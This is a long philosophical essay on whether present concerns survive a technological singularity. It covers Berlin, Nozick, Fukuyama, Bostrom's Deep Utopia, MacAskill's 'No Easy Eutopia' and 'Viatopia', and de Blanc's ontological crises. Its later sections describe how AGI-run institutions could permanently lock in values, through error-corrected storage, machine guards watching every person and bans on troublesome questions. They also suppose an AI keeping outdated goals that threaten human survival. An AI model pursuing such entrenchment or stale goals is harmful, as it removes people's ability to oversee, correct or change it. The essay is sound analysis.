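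Technology could remove some of these conflicts. If doctors could cure every disease, nobody would have to choose between happiness and knowing their diagnosis. Berlin also thought that a society must restrict some people's liberty to feed the hungry, which would be unnecessary if food cost nothing. But a judge can't give a murderer exactly the sentence he deserves and also reduce it. Justice and mercy would still be incompatible in a society without crime, although it would never have to choose between them. Berlin sometimes limited his claim, and First Things' *The One and the Many* quotes him as calling a perfect society incoherent "at any rate in terrestrial terms".

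Conflict between values doesn't show that a society must keep changing. People could settle on one mixture, say with rather more mercy than justice, and keep it for ten thousand years. Berlin relied on history to argue that change continues. In a passage that Philosophy Break quotes, children receive the freedom and comfort their parents longed for, forget the old troubles and face new ones caused by the solutions, "and so on, for ever – and unpredictably". Music streaming and refrigerator gases fit this pattern well, but no number of past cases can prove that it will last for ever.

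In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin also explained why people expect a great transformation to end politics. If everyone agrees on ends, the only questions left are about means, and "experts or machines" can settle those. He was thinking of Marxists who expected this after the revolution. Someone who expects a superintelligence to end politics makes the same assumption about ends, unless she thinks the machine will also change what people want.

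### Nozick's many communities

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick listed people as different as Moses, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor, Henry Ford and Gandhi, and asked whether one kind of life is best for all of them. He thought not, and looked for a utopia that didn't depend on a single best kind of life.

Nozick imagined that you could create any world just by thinking of it, but that everyone in it could do the same and leave. If you imagine a kingdom full of devoted servants, they will leave for worlds where they serve nobody. The only people who stay are those who can't imagine a world they would rather live in. People can't create worlds this way in real life, but there could be many communities that they join or leave as they choose. Each could set strict rules for its own members, such as a monastery that forbids property or a commune that forbids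 marriage, so long as it didn't force outsiders to join.

Nozick compared a society of many communities, which people can join or leave, to a filter. A designer has to know beforehand what people will want, but with a filter people can try many ways of living and drop the ones that fail. If a question nobody has thought of becomes important in 2100, some communities may already suit the answer, and people can move there.

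Leaving isn't always easy, however. Nozick admitted that children are a difficult case, because a child who has grown up in a strict community may not know what else there is. Moving also doesn't help people escape problems that affect every community, such as a warming climate. The framework itself is static, because somebody has to keep enforcing the right to leave however the communities change. That right presupposes separate individuals. If minds could merge and divide, as Vinge expected, it might be unclear who was leaving.

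### Fukuyama's end of history

The best modern case for an end point in politics comes from the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who published an article called "The End of History?" in the summer of 1989 and a book on the subject in 1992. He didn't claim that wars or elections would stop. He claimed that liberal democracy might be the final form of government, because nobody would find a better set of principles. His argument, much of which he took from Hegel, runs roughly as follows:

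1. Countries that use modern science grow richer and stronger, so the others have to follow, and advanced economies work best with markets.
2. People want respect as well as goods.
3. Under kings and slaveholders most people get no respect, and the masters get it only from people they look down on.
4. Liberal democracy gives every citizen equal respect by giving everyone the same rights.
5. So it leaves no deep dissatisfaction that a different system could cure.

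This is much more modest than Bellamy's Boston. A liberal democracy can have poverty, crime and bad governments, and people can keep working on all of them without changing its basic principles. Its constitution would stay fixed while almost everything else kept changing, rather like Nozick's framework.

Setbacks for democracy don't refute Fukuyama's argument on their own. Freedom House, an American organisation, reported that freedom declined worldwide every year from 2006 to 2024, but a country can abandon a good system without having found a better one. To show that Fukuyama was wrong, someone would have to point to a system that people preferred to liberal democracy after living under both, and that gave them something liberal democracy couldn't.

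Premise 5 is also vulnerable to Popper's argument against "historicism", his name for the belief that the future is already written. Quillette's *The Open Society and Its New Enemies* (2025) traces this belief from the Apostles to the Marxists. Popper argued that nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge, and so nobody can rule out a later discovery that produces a dissatisfaction democracy can't cure.

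Fukuyama himself had doubts. He ended his article by suggesting that "centuries of boredom" might restart history. In the book he worried that some people want to be recognised as superior rather than equal, and that if they have no just cause left to fight for, they may fight against the just cause. Ten years after the article he raised a more serious doubt, that his argument assumes human nature stays the same but biotechnology could alter it. He concluded that history can't end while science continues. Premise 2 describes what people want today. If a singularity produced minds that didn't care about respect, we couldn't use the argument to predict how they would govern themselves.

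### Bananas and pure light

Even people without a political plan usually have some picture of a good life in the far future. On his blog, Hands and Cities, Joe Carlsmith divides such pictures into concrete and sublime utopias. A concrete utopia has details on a human scale, such as one friend's hope of sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games all day. A sublime utopia emphasises how far the good future exceeds our understanding.

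Carlsmith thinks that concrete visions of utopia are too small and familiar. He quotes Nick Bostrom, who imagined great apes considering whether to evolve into humans and listing plenty of bananas as an advantage. Humans do have plenty of bananas, but an ape who thought of human life this way would miss much of what it involves.

Sublime utopias avoid this mistake but have almost no content. "Heaven is where angels sing hymns and you see your family again" is concrete, so a person may object that she dislikes hymns. "Heaven is eternal union with God" is less open to such objections but much less exciting. Carlsmith suggests a middle way, in which someone recalls the best moments of her life, notices how much better they were than an ordinary day, and supposes that life could go much further in the same direction. He thinks people who really understood such a world would recognise in it what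 they had loved before.

The apes could use this method too. An ape's best moments might include a full stomach and a long session of grooming, and by extending them she would arrive at better grooming, not at music or mathematics. The method works for goods that people have already experienced, but it can't reveal the kinds that Carlsmith compares to oceans we don't know exist. He admits that humans may be unable to value things so different from what they have now. He also expects any utopia that people actually build to have frictions, conflicts and limits of its own.

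### When machines can do every task

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers the extreme case of a solved world. He supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, so that no practical purpose needs human effort and people can reshape their own nature at will. He then asks what they would do all day.

In a review also called *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom separates two versions of this problem. Under "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work, and people can fill their time with hobbies, sport, art and conversation. Under "deep redundancy", even these activities lose much of their point. People don't need to exercise if tiny robots can condition their bodies while they sleep, or to study if a machine can write knowledge directly into their brains.

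The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against a sense of futility, among them "artificial purpose", such as climbing Everest when nobody needs to, and "sociocultural entanglement", such as making a gift by hand because a friend would value it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* arranges his suggestions by how much a person demands of life.

| What she demands | What Bostrom suggests | A difficulty |
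|---|---|---|
| To feel happy | Engineered bliss, as varied as she likes | She may think it is cheating |
| To enjoy something real | Art and science, with a mind improved to appreciate them | Interesting new works may run out |
| To face a challenge | Games and mountains, with agreed rules against help | Perfect predictions could spoil the contest |
| To make a difference | Someone promises to be sad unless she reaches the summit | It is contrived |
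| To do what no machine can do for her | Religious ritual, or a dead grandmother's last wish | The belief or custom may not survive |

Hammerton finds the discussion rich but incomplete. According to a leading theory of meaning in life, by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must produce something of value, which people in a solved world couldn't do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't defend this view against rival theories or say how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

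The solved world would also leave some questions open. Bostrom briefly suggests zones in which machines give no help, so that a climber who falls can die. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if she lies injured in a crevasse, regrets her choice and calls for rescue. Should the law let people enter a zone where nobody will answer? Machines could carry out either policy perfectly, but people would still have to choose between them. The reviewer therefore suspects that politics, which the book hardly discusses, could remain a source of purpose.

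Robin Hanson objects to the question itself in his Overcoming Bias post *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*. He doesn't believe anyone living in such a world would share the values of a present-day Western academic. People in other cultures and centuries have wanted honour, victory over their enemies or countless descendants, and Bostrom's book has little to offer them. This objection is fair if the book is a forecast, but it matters less if the aim is to learn what people value now. Bostrom compared the book to a particle accelerator, which studies ordinary matter under extreme conditions, which suggests the second aim.

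Vernor Vinge had raised the same problem in his 1998 reply to critics. He suggested that people might one day attain any goal they could state and objectively measure, then asked, "So, what do you do after that, Human?" Physics rules out some goals, but the question still applies to the others.

The conditions in Vinge's sentence leave more to do than they seem to. Two runners can each state the goal of winning the same race, and either could attain it, but they can't both. Nobody can objectively measure whether one friend has truly forgiven another. Some goals also include who does the work. A woman who wants to write a novel herself doesn't get what she wants when a machine writes a better one. There may also be goals that no human can state because nobody has the concepts yet.

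Reaching a goal can also change it. Vinge could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but he thought that to live for a billion he would have to become something much greater than he was. He didn't object to that, but he noticed that immortality was then not quite what he had wanted.

### A narrow target

Bostrom asks whether people would be satisfied with a solved world, while William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether it would be anywhere near the best one possible. Their essay *No Easy Eutopia*, part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live very happy lives and are free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer.

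The essay argues that the common-sense utopia could still contain a terrible flaw that its inhabitants don't notice. Most past societies had such flaws, including many that kept slaves or subjugated women, and often even the victims didn't see that these arrangements were wrong. The utopia's inhabitants might own billions of conscious computer programs and treat them as mere tools. Or they might choose the wrong population size. Some theories of population ethics favour a vast number of modestly happy lives and others a smaller number of excellent ones, so a world that is nearly ideal on one theory can be a huge waste on another.

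MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future is the product of many such factors rather than their sum. If there are five factors and society achieves 80 per cent on each, the result is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent of the best feasible value. That is less than the 50 per cent they require for a "mostly-great" future. If society gets four exactly right but achieves only 10 per cent on the fifth, the result is 10 per cent.

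In a discussion of the essay's summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), the researcher Carl Shulman objected that if value were so fragile, improving one factor would hardly help, because the others would still be wrong. MacAskill answered that this depends on how many factors there are. If value is the product of the factors, raising one from 80 to 100 per cent always makes the total a quarter larger. With five factors that all start at 80 per cent, the total rises from 33 to 41 per cent of its maximum. With a hundred, it rises from about 2 to 2.5 ten-billionths.

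The essay defines these percentages using gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between it and extinction is exactly as good as having the other for certain. MacAskill and finm admit that they would intuitively choose the common-sense utopia for certain over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. That choice implies that the common-sense utopia has more than a tenth of the best possible value, but they conclude that the intuition is probably mistaken.

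Their argument is that most precise theories of value are "fussy", meaning that only a few futures come close to the best. For instance, if value grows in proportion to total happiness, a nearly ideal civilisation has to use almost every galaxy it can reach, and use it as efficiently as possible. Theories on which value levels off can be fussy too. On one natural version, using as little as one part in 10²² of resources for something bad is enough to stop a future from being mostly great. They do find a theory that is easier to satisfy, but they think it has even worse consequences elsewhere.

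A reader who trusts the intuition more than the theories can treat the argument's conclusion as evidence against the theories. It is hard to think of anything else in which one flaw in 10²² would matter so much. But the list of possible flaws is convincing without the arithmetic, and it is enough to show that solving our present problems wouldn't guarantee a perfect future. A world could solve every problem that most people now complain about and still be seriously wrong in a way they hadn't considered. Such a world could also be very good. A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value needn't be barren or hollow.

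### Better without a best

Present problems are still worth solving. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared that it was gone. Governments have since argued for decades about whether to destroy the last samples of the virus, which two laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep. Nobody could have faced that question in 1900, but it doesn't make anyone regret the end of smallpox. Popper recommended removing definite evils such as this instead of pursuing an abstract good. Stopping the refrigerator poisonings was also worth doing, and the gases show only that people should keep checking the remedy.

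People can also judge that one society is better than another without knowing what the best one would be. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing about Everest. However, a society that accepts only immediate improvements may get stuck where reaching a better state would require things to get worse first.

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, rejects utopianism because earlier generations were sure of ideals that now look dreadful. He also thinks Popper's piecemeal method is not enough if superintelligence brings many huge problems at once, since it gives no way to decide which to tackle first, or whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down for safety. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of society from which people could find their way to a very good future, whatever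 that turns out to be. Similarly, lost travellers who don't know where they should go can still head for higher ground and look around.

MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of goods that people want whatever else they want. For a society, he suggests, these include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, a very low risk of catastrophe, and keeping options open. The list is not entirely neutral, since a community of hermits might consider great wealth a danger, and some of the warriors Hanson had in mind would not have wanted to avoid war. But far more people could accept it than Bellamy's Boston, and MacAskill calls it provisional. Viatopia is kinetic, like Wells's utopia, but it also has a purpose, which Wells's lacked.

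A finished world might also be pleasant to live in. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom compares life without further growth to a kaleidoscope, whose rules never change although its patterns are always new. He also suggests that a cup of tea may be as good on a person's two-hundredth birthday as it was a century earlier. He distinguishes boredom, a feeling that people could learn to switch off, from boringness, which belongs to the life itself. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a man edits his own mind so that he takes deep satisfaction in carving table legs. He carves many thousands of them without getting bored, though many readers wouldn't want his life.

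*The AI singularity … then what?*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, disputes the belief that paradise would be dull. It retells a scene from the film *Adaptation* in which a writer wants to make a film where nothing much happens, as in real life, and a screenwriting teacher shouts at him that people murder, starve, fall in love and betray one another every day. Murder and starvation would disappear from any decent utopia, but love and betrayal depend on other people rather than on shortages, so they could remain even if machines made everything else abundant.

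According to a 2026 essay in Nautilus, if machines made all the discoveries, scientists would probably turn from producing useful results to asking what the results mean. People have continued to value other human skills after machines surpassed them. Chess computers have beaten the best players since 1997, but more people play chess now than ever before. A fast car can cover a marathon course in about 12 minutes, but crowds still watch runners who take two hours. Quartz watches nearly destroyed the Swiss watch industry in the 1970s, but it recovered by selling intricate mechanical watches to people who didn't need them to tell the time.

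Science is less like chess than this suggests. A chess player who wants to beat an opponent of her own strength can still do so when computers play better, but many scientists want to be the first to find something out, and they can't be if a machine already knows it. They might not be able to turn to explaining the results instead, if the machine can do that better too. But someone who wants to understand a thing still has to do the understanding herself, however good her teacher is. The essay compares such machines to aliens who arrive already knowing everything we hope to discover. People might need generations to learn what the aliens knew, and they would argue with the aliens and one another about what it meant.

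## Which present concerns could outlast the transition?

A concern usually depends on some condition, and a singularity might remove some of these conditions and leave others. In the early 1950s, for example, many American parents kept their children away from swimming pools in summer because they were afraid of polio. A vaccine arrived in 1955, and within ten years the fear had mostly gone. Parents still worried about their children's health, because children could still catch other diseases.

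### What the concerns depend on

| Concern | Condition behind it | What a singularity could do to the condition | A question people might then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Ageing bodies | Remove it, though accidents would still happen | How often should I save a copy of my mind? |
| Scarcity | Finite resources | Change it: goods become cheap, but energy and space stay limited | Who gets which stars? |
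| Status | Rivalry | Leave it | May people with improved brains enter the contest? |
| Justice | Many agents with different aims | Leave it, unless one agent takes control | Does each copy of a person get a vote? |
| Personal identity | One mind in one body | Remove it, if people can copy minds | Which copy owes my debts? |
| Understanding | Ignorance | Change it: machines know more, but people still have to learn it | Which of the machines' discoveries should I study? |

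Ending ageing would postpone death without abolishing it. If nobody aged, but accidents, violence and the like still killed one person in 2,000 every year, people would live for about 2,000 years on average. They might fear death more than we do, since a thirty-year-old who took up motorcycling would be risking 2,000 years instead of fifty. If people could also store copies of their minds, a woman who died in a crash would lose only the weeks since she last saved a copy, provided that the copy was really her.

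Some resources could remain scarce even if people became enormously wealthy. William MacAskill estimates in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the Sun probably gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. But the number of stars within reach is finite, so people would have to decide how to share them out. Most would go to the groups that are strongest at the time if stars belong to whoever arrives first, or to the richest if they are auctioned.

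Rivalry for status would remain even if nobody lacked anything else, because no technology can put more than a tenth of people in the top tenth. But it might become less bitter. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that people still treat competition as deadly because of millions of years of evolution, even though losers can now copy the winners' methods or join their businesses. He thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

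The table isn't enough to predict what people will care about, because a concern can outlast the condition that gave rise to it. An adder last killed someone in Britain in 1975, but many British people are still afraid of snakes. A concern can also disappear while the condition remains. MacAskill expects that people will one day be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, and someone who could do that might remove her desire for status while her rivals kept theirs.

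### Minds that can copy and merge

Vinge thought that good and evil, as people now understand them, depend on minds being separate and unchanging. He had in mind cases where minds are copied or merged. Suppose a man embezzles a million pounds and then makes a hundred copies of himself. All of them remember planning the theft, but a court that imprisoned all hundred would be punishing one crime a hundred times. If one copy then merged with an honest person, the court would have to decide whether the result was a thief.

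He suggested that people might instead distinguish self from others by how much information passes between them. Two people in conversation exchange roughly 40 bits a second, whereas about 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of one brain. Vinge thought a plug into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, 25,000 times as much as speech. On this view, people who shared enough such links would gradually become one person, and "Is she the same person as him?" would have answers such as "mostly".

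Living for ever would raise a similar problem. Vinge wrote that after a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would look more like "a repeating tape loop than a person", while one that kept growing might eventually feel little for the person it had once been. Someone who wants to live for ever might therefore come to care about his present self about as much as he now cares about the toddler he used to be.

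The larger minds might also use human-level ones as components, each so devoted to a single task that people today would consider it mentally ill. Vinge saw the beginnings of an ethics for such a world in a rule he remembered from I. J. Good, which was to treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He admitted that it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. The weaker party may be unable to return the favor, as when a person spares a mouse.

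All these minds would still need energy and somewhere to run, and they could still want the same things. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this point about copies in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. People's aims are partly about themselves, so two copies of one woman could come into conflict because each wanted to be happy herself. Merging could end some disputes, such as a quarrel between two neighbours over a fence, but the merged mind would still have to decide where to put the fence.

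Vinge's claim is therefore most convincing for blame, promises and punishment, which depend on knowing who did what. It is less convincing for fairness, because dividing a limited supply among those who want it is a familiar problem, whether they are strangers or copies of one another.

### The track hypothesis

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Nick Bostrom described a way for present concerns to outlast the conditions that produced them. His argument was roughly this:

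1. People will create the first superintelligence, and unless they make a serious mistake, it will have the values they give it.
2. It will keep its most basic values.
3. Its technology will let it shape the world to suit them.
4. So the world will settle into whatever arrangement contains most of what it values.

Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. Each set of values defines a track, and once events are on a track, they follow it to the end. To work out where the world might end up, a forecaster would list the values that influential people are likely to hold when someone builds the first superintelligence.

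People who reject premise 2 often suppose that a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and choose a worthier aim. Bostrom replied that this is at most a fact about human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, although he couldn't imagine why anyone would build such a machine.

If the hypothesis is right, the concerns of a few people at one moment could last longer than any have so far. People might still be praying seven times a day in a million years if an order of monks had built the first superintelligence, regardless of whether anyone still got ill or died. But some values don't specify how things should end up. A superintelligence might always aim to let people decide things for themselves, and nobody could infer from that aim what they would decide.

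### How lock-in would work

Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would keep its values. Finnveden and colleagues (2022) work out how an institution run by AGI could ensure this.

The institution begins by storing its values exactly. Founders have so far had to rely on writing, which leaves out most of what they thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about embryo research. But an institution could store a whole mind, either a copy of a founder's brain or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders. Whenever a new dilemma came up, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it.

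The institution then protects the stored mind from random errors. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong in a year. If the institution keeps three copies, compares them every year and corrects any that differs from the majority, it loses the bit only when at least two copies go wrong in the same year, which has about a three-in-a-million chance of happening. With five copies, the chance of losing the bit is about one in a hundred million. The institution can protect its calculations in the same way, by running each step on several machines and using the most common result.

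Voting doesn't help if a meteorite destroys all five copies at once, so the institution also keeps copies in many places. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that there is about a one in 10,000 chance per century of a natural catastrophe ending civilisation for good. At that rate, a civilisation would last a million years on average. A civilisation of machines could last longer, because it wouldn't need crops and could run on nuclear power if dust from a volcano or an asteroid impact blocked the Sun.

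The remaining threat to such an institution is people who want to overthrow it. Coups usually depend on soldiers who join in or stand aside, and strikes depend on workers whom the rulers need. An institution whose machines did all the fighting and work would have neither weakness. It could even assign a machine to watch every person. Finnveden and his colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about ten dollars an hour to rent enough chips to match a human brain, so running one of these guards around the clock would have cost nearly 90,000 dollars a year. Even if computing became only six times cheaper every decade, the slowest historical rate they cite, the cost would fall to about 400 dollars a year after thirty years. They think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

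These steps assume that the institution already dominates the world and that its machines reliably pursue the stored values. Finnveden and his colleagues are confident about storage and defence, but less confident that the machines would be reliable. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They say much less about whether anyone would want to build such a society.

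### From ten years to a million

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have turned out differently, last about as long as civilisation does, and make the future predictably better or worse. He thinks values matter more than rulers, because a regime can fall while its values survive.

MacAskill explains why the constant change of the past need not continue. People who wanted to control the future have always died, and they couldn't choose what the next generation would believe or make their institutions obey them after death. New technology could remove each of these limits. In one of his examples, Stalin copies his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with himself. A less dramatic possibility is that parents and companies design children and machines to share the morality of their time. A dictator who could design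 people's values wouldn't need secret police, because nobody would want to rebel.

It is uncertain how much difference immortality would make. Finnveden and his colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators apparently lose power for reasons other than aging, so immortality would matter mainly for rulers who had already dealt with the other threats to their power.

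Rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can make itself secure for ten years and uses that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Longer terms alone don't make rule permanent, however. If the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, its chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰), and this keeps falling towards zero with further stages. Permanent rule is possible only if the risk also shrinks quickly from one stage to the next. If it halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. MacAskill's case therefore depends on rulers getting better at ruling faster than new dangers appear. He expects dangers to become rarer as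 society approaches "technological maturity", when people have made nearly all the inventions they ever will.

### A future that is easier to predict

If some values did become permanent, the later world could be more predictable than ours. Someone who read a constitution in 2200 that could no longer be changed could say with some confidence what the law would be in the year 100,000, whereas nobody in 1700 could have said what Europeans would believe about slavery or divorce in 2000.

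This conflicts with the second premise of the argument about future questions, that foresight fails beyond the transition. Foresight might be worst just before values settle, when several outcomes are still open, and improve afterwards. MacAskill compares the past to a spinning roulette wheel, which is unpredictable until the ball drops into a slot. A gambler can't predict which slot it will be, but knows what the slots are and that the ball will stop. People today know much less than that about the possible outcomes, but they can at least work out what would make an outcome stable.

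Lock-in also weakens the third premise, which relies on a past pattern of great changes replacing people's questions. Those changes happened while people were dying, losing wars and inventing things. The pattern might not continue in a society where all three had stopped.

Predictable values wouldn't make every question predictable, though. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could guard against every source of change except those it approves of, such as voting or moral reflection. People would then still hold elections a million years later, but nobody today could say what the elections would be about. Even Bostrom's bench-maker would have questions to answer, such as which alloy lasts longest and whether an object counts as a bench if nobody is left to sit on it.

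### Drift, rivals and disagreement

Even if an institution stored its values perfectly, it could still lose them because the AI systems acting on them have to learn. In people, values are mixed up with habits and intuitions, so new experiences can change them, and the same may be true of AI. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest resetting the AI systems often and giving several fresh copies of the original system the same evidence in different orders. If the copies reach different conclusions, something other than the evidence is influencing them.

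The remedy has a limit, since a judge from the year 2100 who had to settle a case in the year 50,000 would first have to learn nearly 48,000 years of history, which might change her. The paper accepts that an institution could respond by banning troublesome arguments and, in the extreme, by halting philosophy. By stopping people from questioning their values, lock-in might therefore preserve concerns that wouldn't survive examination.

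Competition is another danger, because values that were harmless in one age can put a society at a disadvantage in the next. Farming let people live together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and this probably made people more willing to accept inequality. An institution with no rivals on Earth wouldn't face such pressure until it met aliens. Without a single ruler, values could stay fixed only if defence remained much easier than attack. That advantage has never lasted. For example, cannon eventually brought down castle walls. MacAskill thinks that star systems might be so hard to conquer that their first owners could keep them indefinitely. In that case, thousands of unchanging societies could exist, differing from one another more than any two countries do now.

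The people in control may also disagree about what to lock in. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest that those people could jointly design an AI to enforce a compromise. But people who can't agree often settle on vague words, which someone has to interpret later. MacAskill compares asking a stored AI about its constitution to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American one. By 1791, three years after ratification, Madison and Hamilton disagreed over whether the Constitution allowed a national bank, so storing both minds would have preserved that disagreement.

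*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that even one mind doesn't have a single aim that could be locked in. Evolution gave people many different drives that only roughly serve survival and reproduction, and language models get most of their values from texts by people who disagree with one another. On this view, an intelligent machine needs many flexible values to cope with an unpredictable world and wouldn't reduce them to one.

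This is a good objection to the park benches but a weaker objection to lock-in, since an institution could store a mixture of values as easily as a single aim. The need for flexibility also depends on how unpredictable the world is. If the institution had no rivals and had stopped most inventions, it might survive with values that would have ruined it earlier.

### Goals that no longer fit the world

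The bench-maker's difficulty in deciding what counts as a bench is a mild example of an ontological crisis, a term from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An agent's ontology is its picture of what the world contains. If an agent's goal refers to something in that picture, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning once the agent adopts a better picture.

De Blanc describes a machine that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It has learned classical physics, so it represents temperature as the movement of atoms. Then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't basic and have no sharp boundaries. The machine's new model might not include atoms, and it would have to work out what its old goal now required.

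He proposed a partial solution. Call the old picture O₀ and the new one O₁, and let U be the function that scores how good each state in O₀ is. The machine looks for a translation φ that matches each state in O₁ with one or more states in O₀, each with a probability. It can then judge a new state by translating it into O₀ and applying U. To find φ, it also looks for a translation in the other direction and adjusts both until each picture, after translation, predicts nearly the same movements and observations as the other.

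De Blanc tested this on a machine in a corridor. The machine's model of the corridor had four places, and its goal was to stand at the right-hand end. The model was then corrected to five places. The machine could detect when it was at either end but could not tell the places in between apart. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new right-hand end with the old one almost perfectly, so the goal carried over. It matched the new middle place about equally with the two old places between the ends. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the middle place would have counted as half a success, which the programmer had never intended.

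The method works only for small, simple models, as de Blanc acknowledged, and it relies on the two pictures being similar, which they sometimes aren't. Suppose that in 1650 an English government had locked in the rule that people must obey the family God had appointed to rule them. A machine that enforced the rule and later concluded that God appoints no families would have nobody to obey. It might choose the nearest Stuart, obey whoever was in power, or decide that the rule no longer required anything, and the rule's exact wording wouldn't settle which it should do.

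According to *Ontological Crisis*, a page on LessWrong, a machine that kept following its old goals after such a change could in the worst case threaten human survival. It might instead lose its ability to make sense of the world and become harmless.

People go through such crises too, and usually recover. Many people who stopped believing in immortal souls kept loving their children, because that love had never depended on a definition of a child. The Human Iterations blog essay *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) suggests that people survive big changes in belief because their goals are imperfect and their sense of self is fragile. If that is right, anyone who wants permanent values faces a dilemma. A precisely defined goal may one day have nothing to apply to, while a loosely defined one can adapt to new knowledge but may also drift. An institution could avoid the dilemma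 by never changing its picture of the world, but then it would have to stop learning.

### How questions could stop changing

Inquiry would be complete if people had answered every question they could ask, and new questions would then stop appearing. Technological maturity wouldn't be enough, since people could run out of inventions and still argue about history or justice. Kant's principle that each answer leads to a new question is another reason to doubt that inquiry could be completed. Even if it were, nobody could be sure of it. In 1894 Albert Michelson said that physicists had probably established most of the great underlying principles of their subject, and Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the following year.

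Under lock-in, people could still have new questions to ask, but those in control would prevent the ones that threatened their values. They might not need an open ban, because they could design people who had no interest in those questions, or machines that always changed the subject.

Questions could also stop changing through stagnation, if people remain free to ask new ones but lose the ability or desire to. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent forecast something like this in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). He thought progress would undermine itself, partly because people raised in comfort and security would lose the drive to master the world. Most of them would be content, which is why he called it a golden age.

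Vinge expected a similar plateau if nobody managed to build superhuman minds. According to Vinge, Stent acknowledged that the development of intelligence beyond the human level would be enough to upset his own forecast. Stagnation is therefore mainly a forecast for a world without a singularity, although people could still stagnate while machines went on inquiring.

The difference matters most to anyone who wants to restart inquiry. In a stagnant society, one curious person with enough time might do so. Under lock-in, she would have to get past guards built to stop her, and in a completed world she would find nothing new to ask. But she might not know which of these worlds she lived in, because an institution that had banned dangerous questions would have good reason to teach that people had already answered them all.

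## What is worth asking now?

Even if people today can't state the questions of a later age, it can still be worth preparing for them, because early choices can determine which questions later people can answer. In the early 1870s Heinrich Schliemann looked for Homer's Troy by having workmen dig a huge trench through a mound in what is now Turkey. They destroyed part of the level that most archaeologists now connect with the Trojan War. Schliemann couldn't have foreseen radiocarbon dating, which chemists invented in the 1940s, but his digging limited what anyone could later learn with it. Archaeologists now often leave part of a site untouched for people with better methods and other questions, without knowing what those questions will be.

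Lock-in would limit later people far more than Schliemann's trench did. Nick Bostrom objected to Vinge that if the future were completely unpredictable, there would be no reason to steer at all, but ignorance is usually partial. A person may know of reasons on both sides but be unable to weigh them, or may have overlooked a possible outcome.

### Reasons that nobody can weigh

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) points out that if someone stops to help an old lady across the road, both of them will be in slightly different places for the rest of the day, and so will the people they delay. If one of those people conceives a child that night, a few seconds' difference will almost certainly mean a different child, and everything that child does will be an effect of the help.

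Such effects tend to spread, because a different child has different descendants, although some philosophers have hoped that they fade like ripples on a pond. They also do not cancel out. If the help had 10,000 later effects, each as large as the help and equally likely to be good or bad, their total would on average be about 80 times as large as the help, for better or worse. So nobody can be much more than 50 per cent sure that helping will turn out better than walking past.

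Greaves thinks we can still choose sensibly. Helping the old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her is just as likely to. Effects that are equally likely either way don't change which choice has the higher expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, so the comparison depends only on the help itself.

This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, by which we should give two possibilities the same probability if our evidence favours neither. The philosopher James Lenman rejects it because it can lead to contradictions. When someone is about to take an unknown book from a shelf, the probability that it is red is a half if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but a tenth if we divide them into ten colours. Greaves answers that this shows only that the principle needs restrictions. Doctors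 rely on some version of it when they interpret medical trials.

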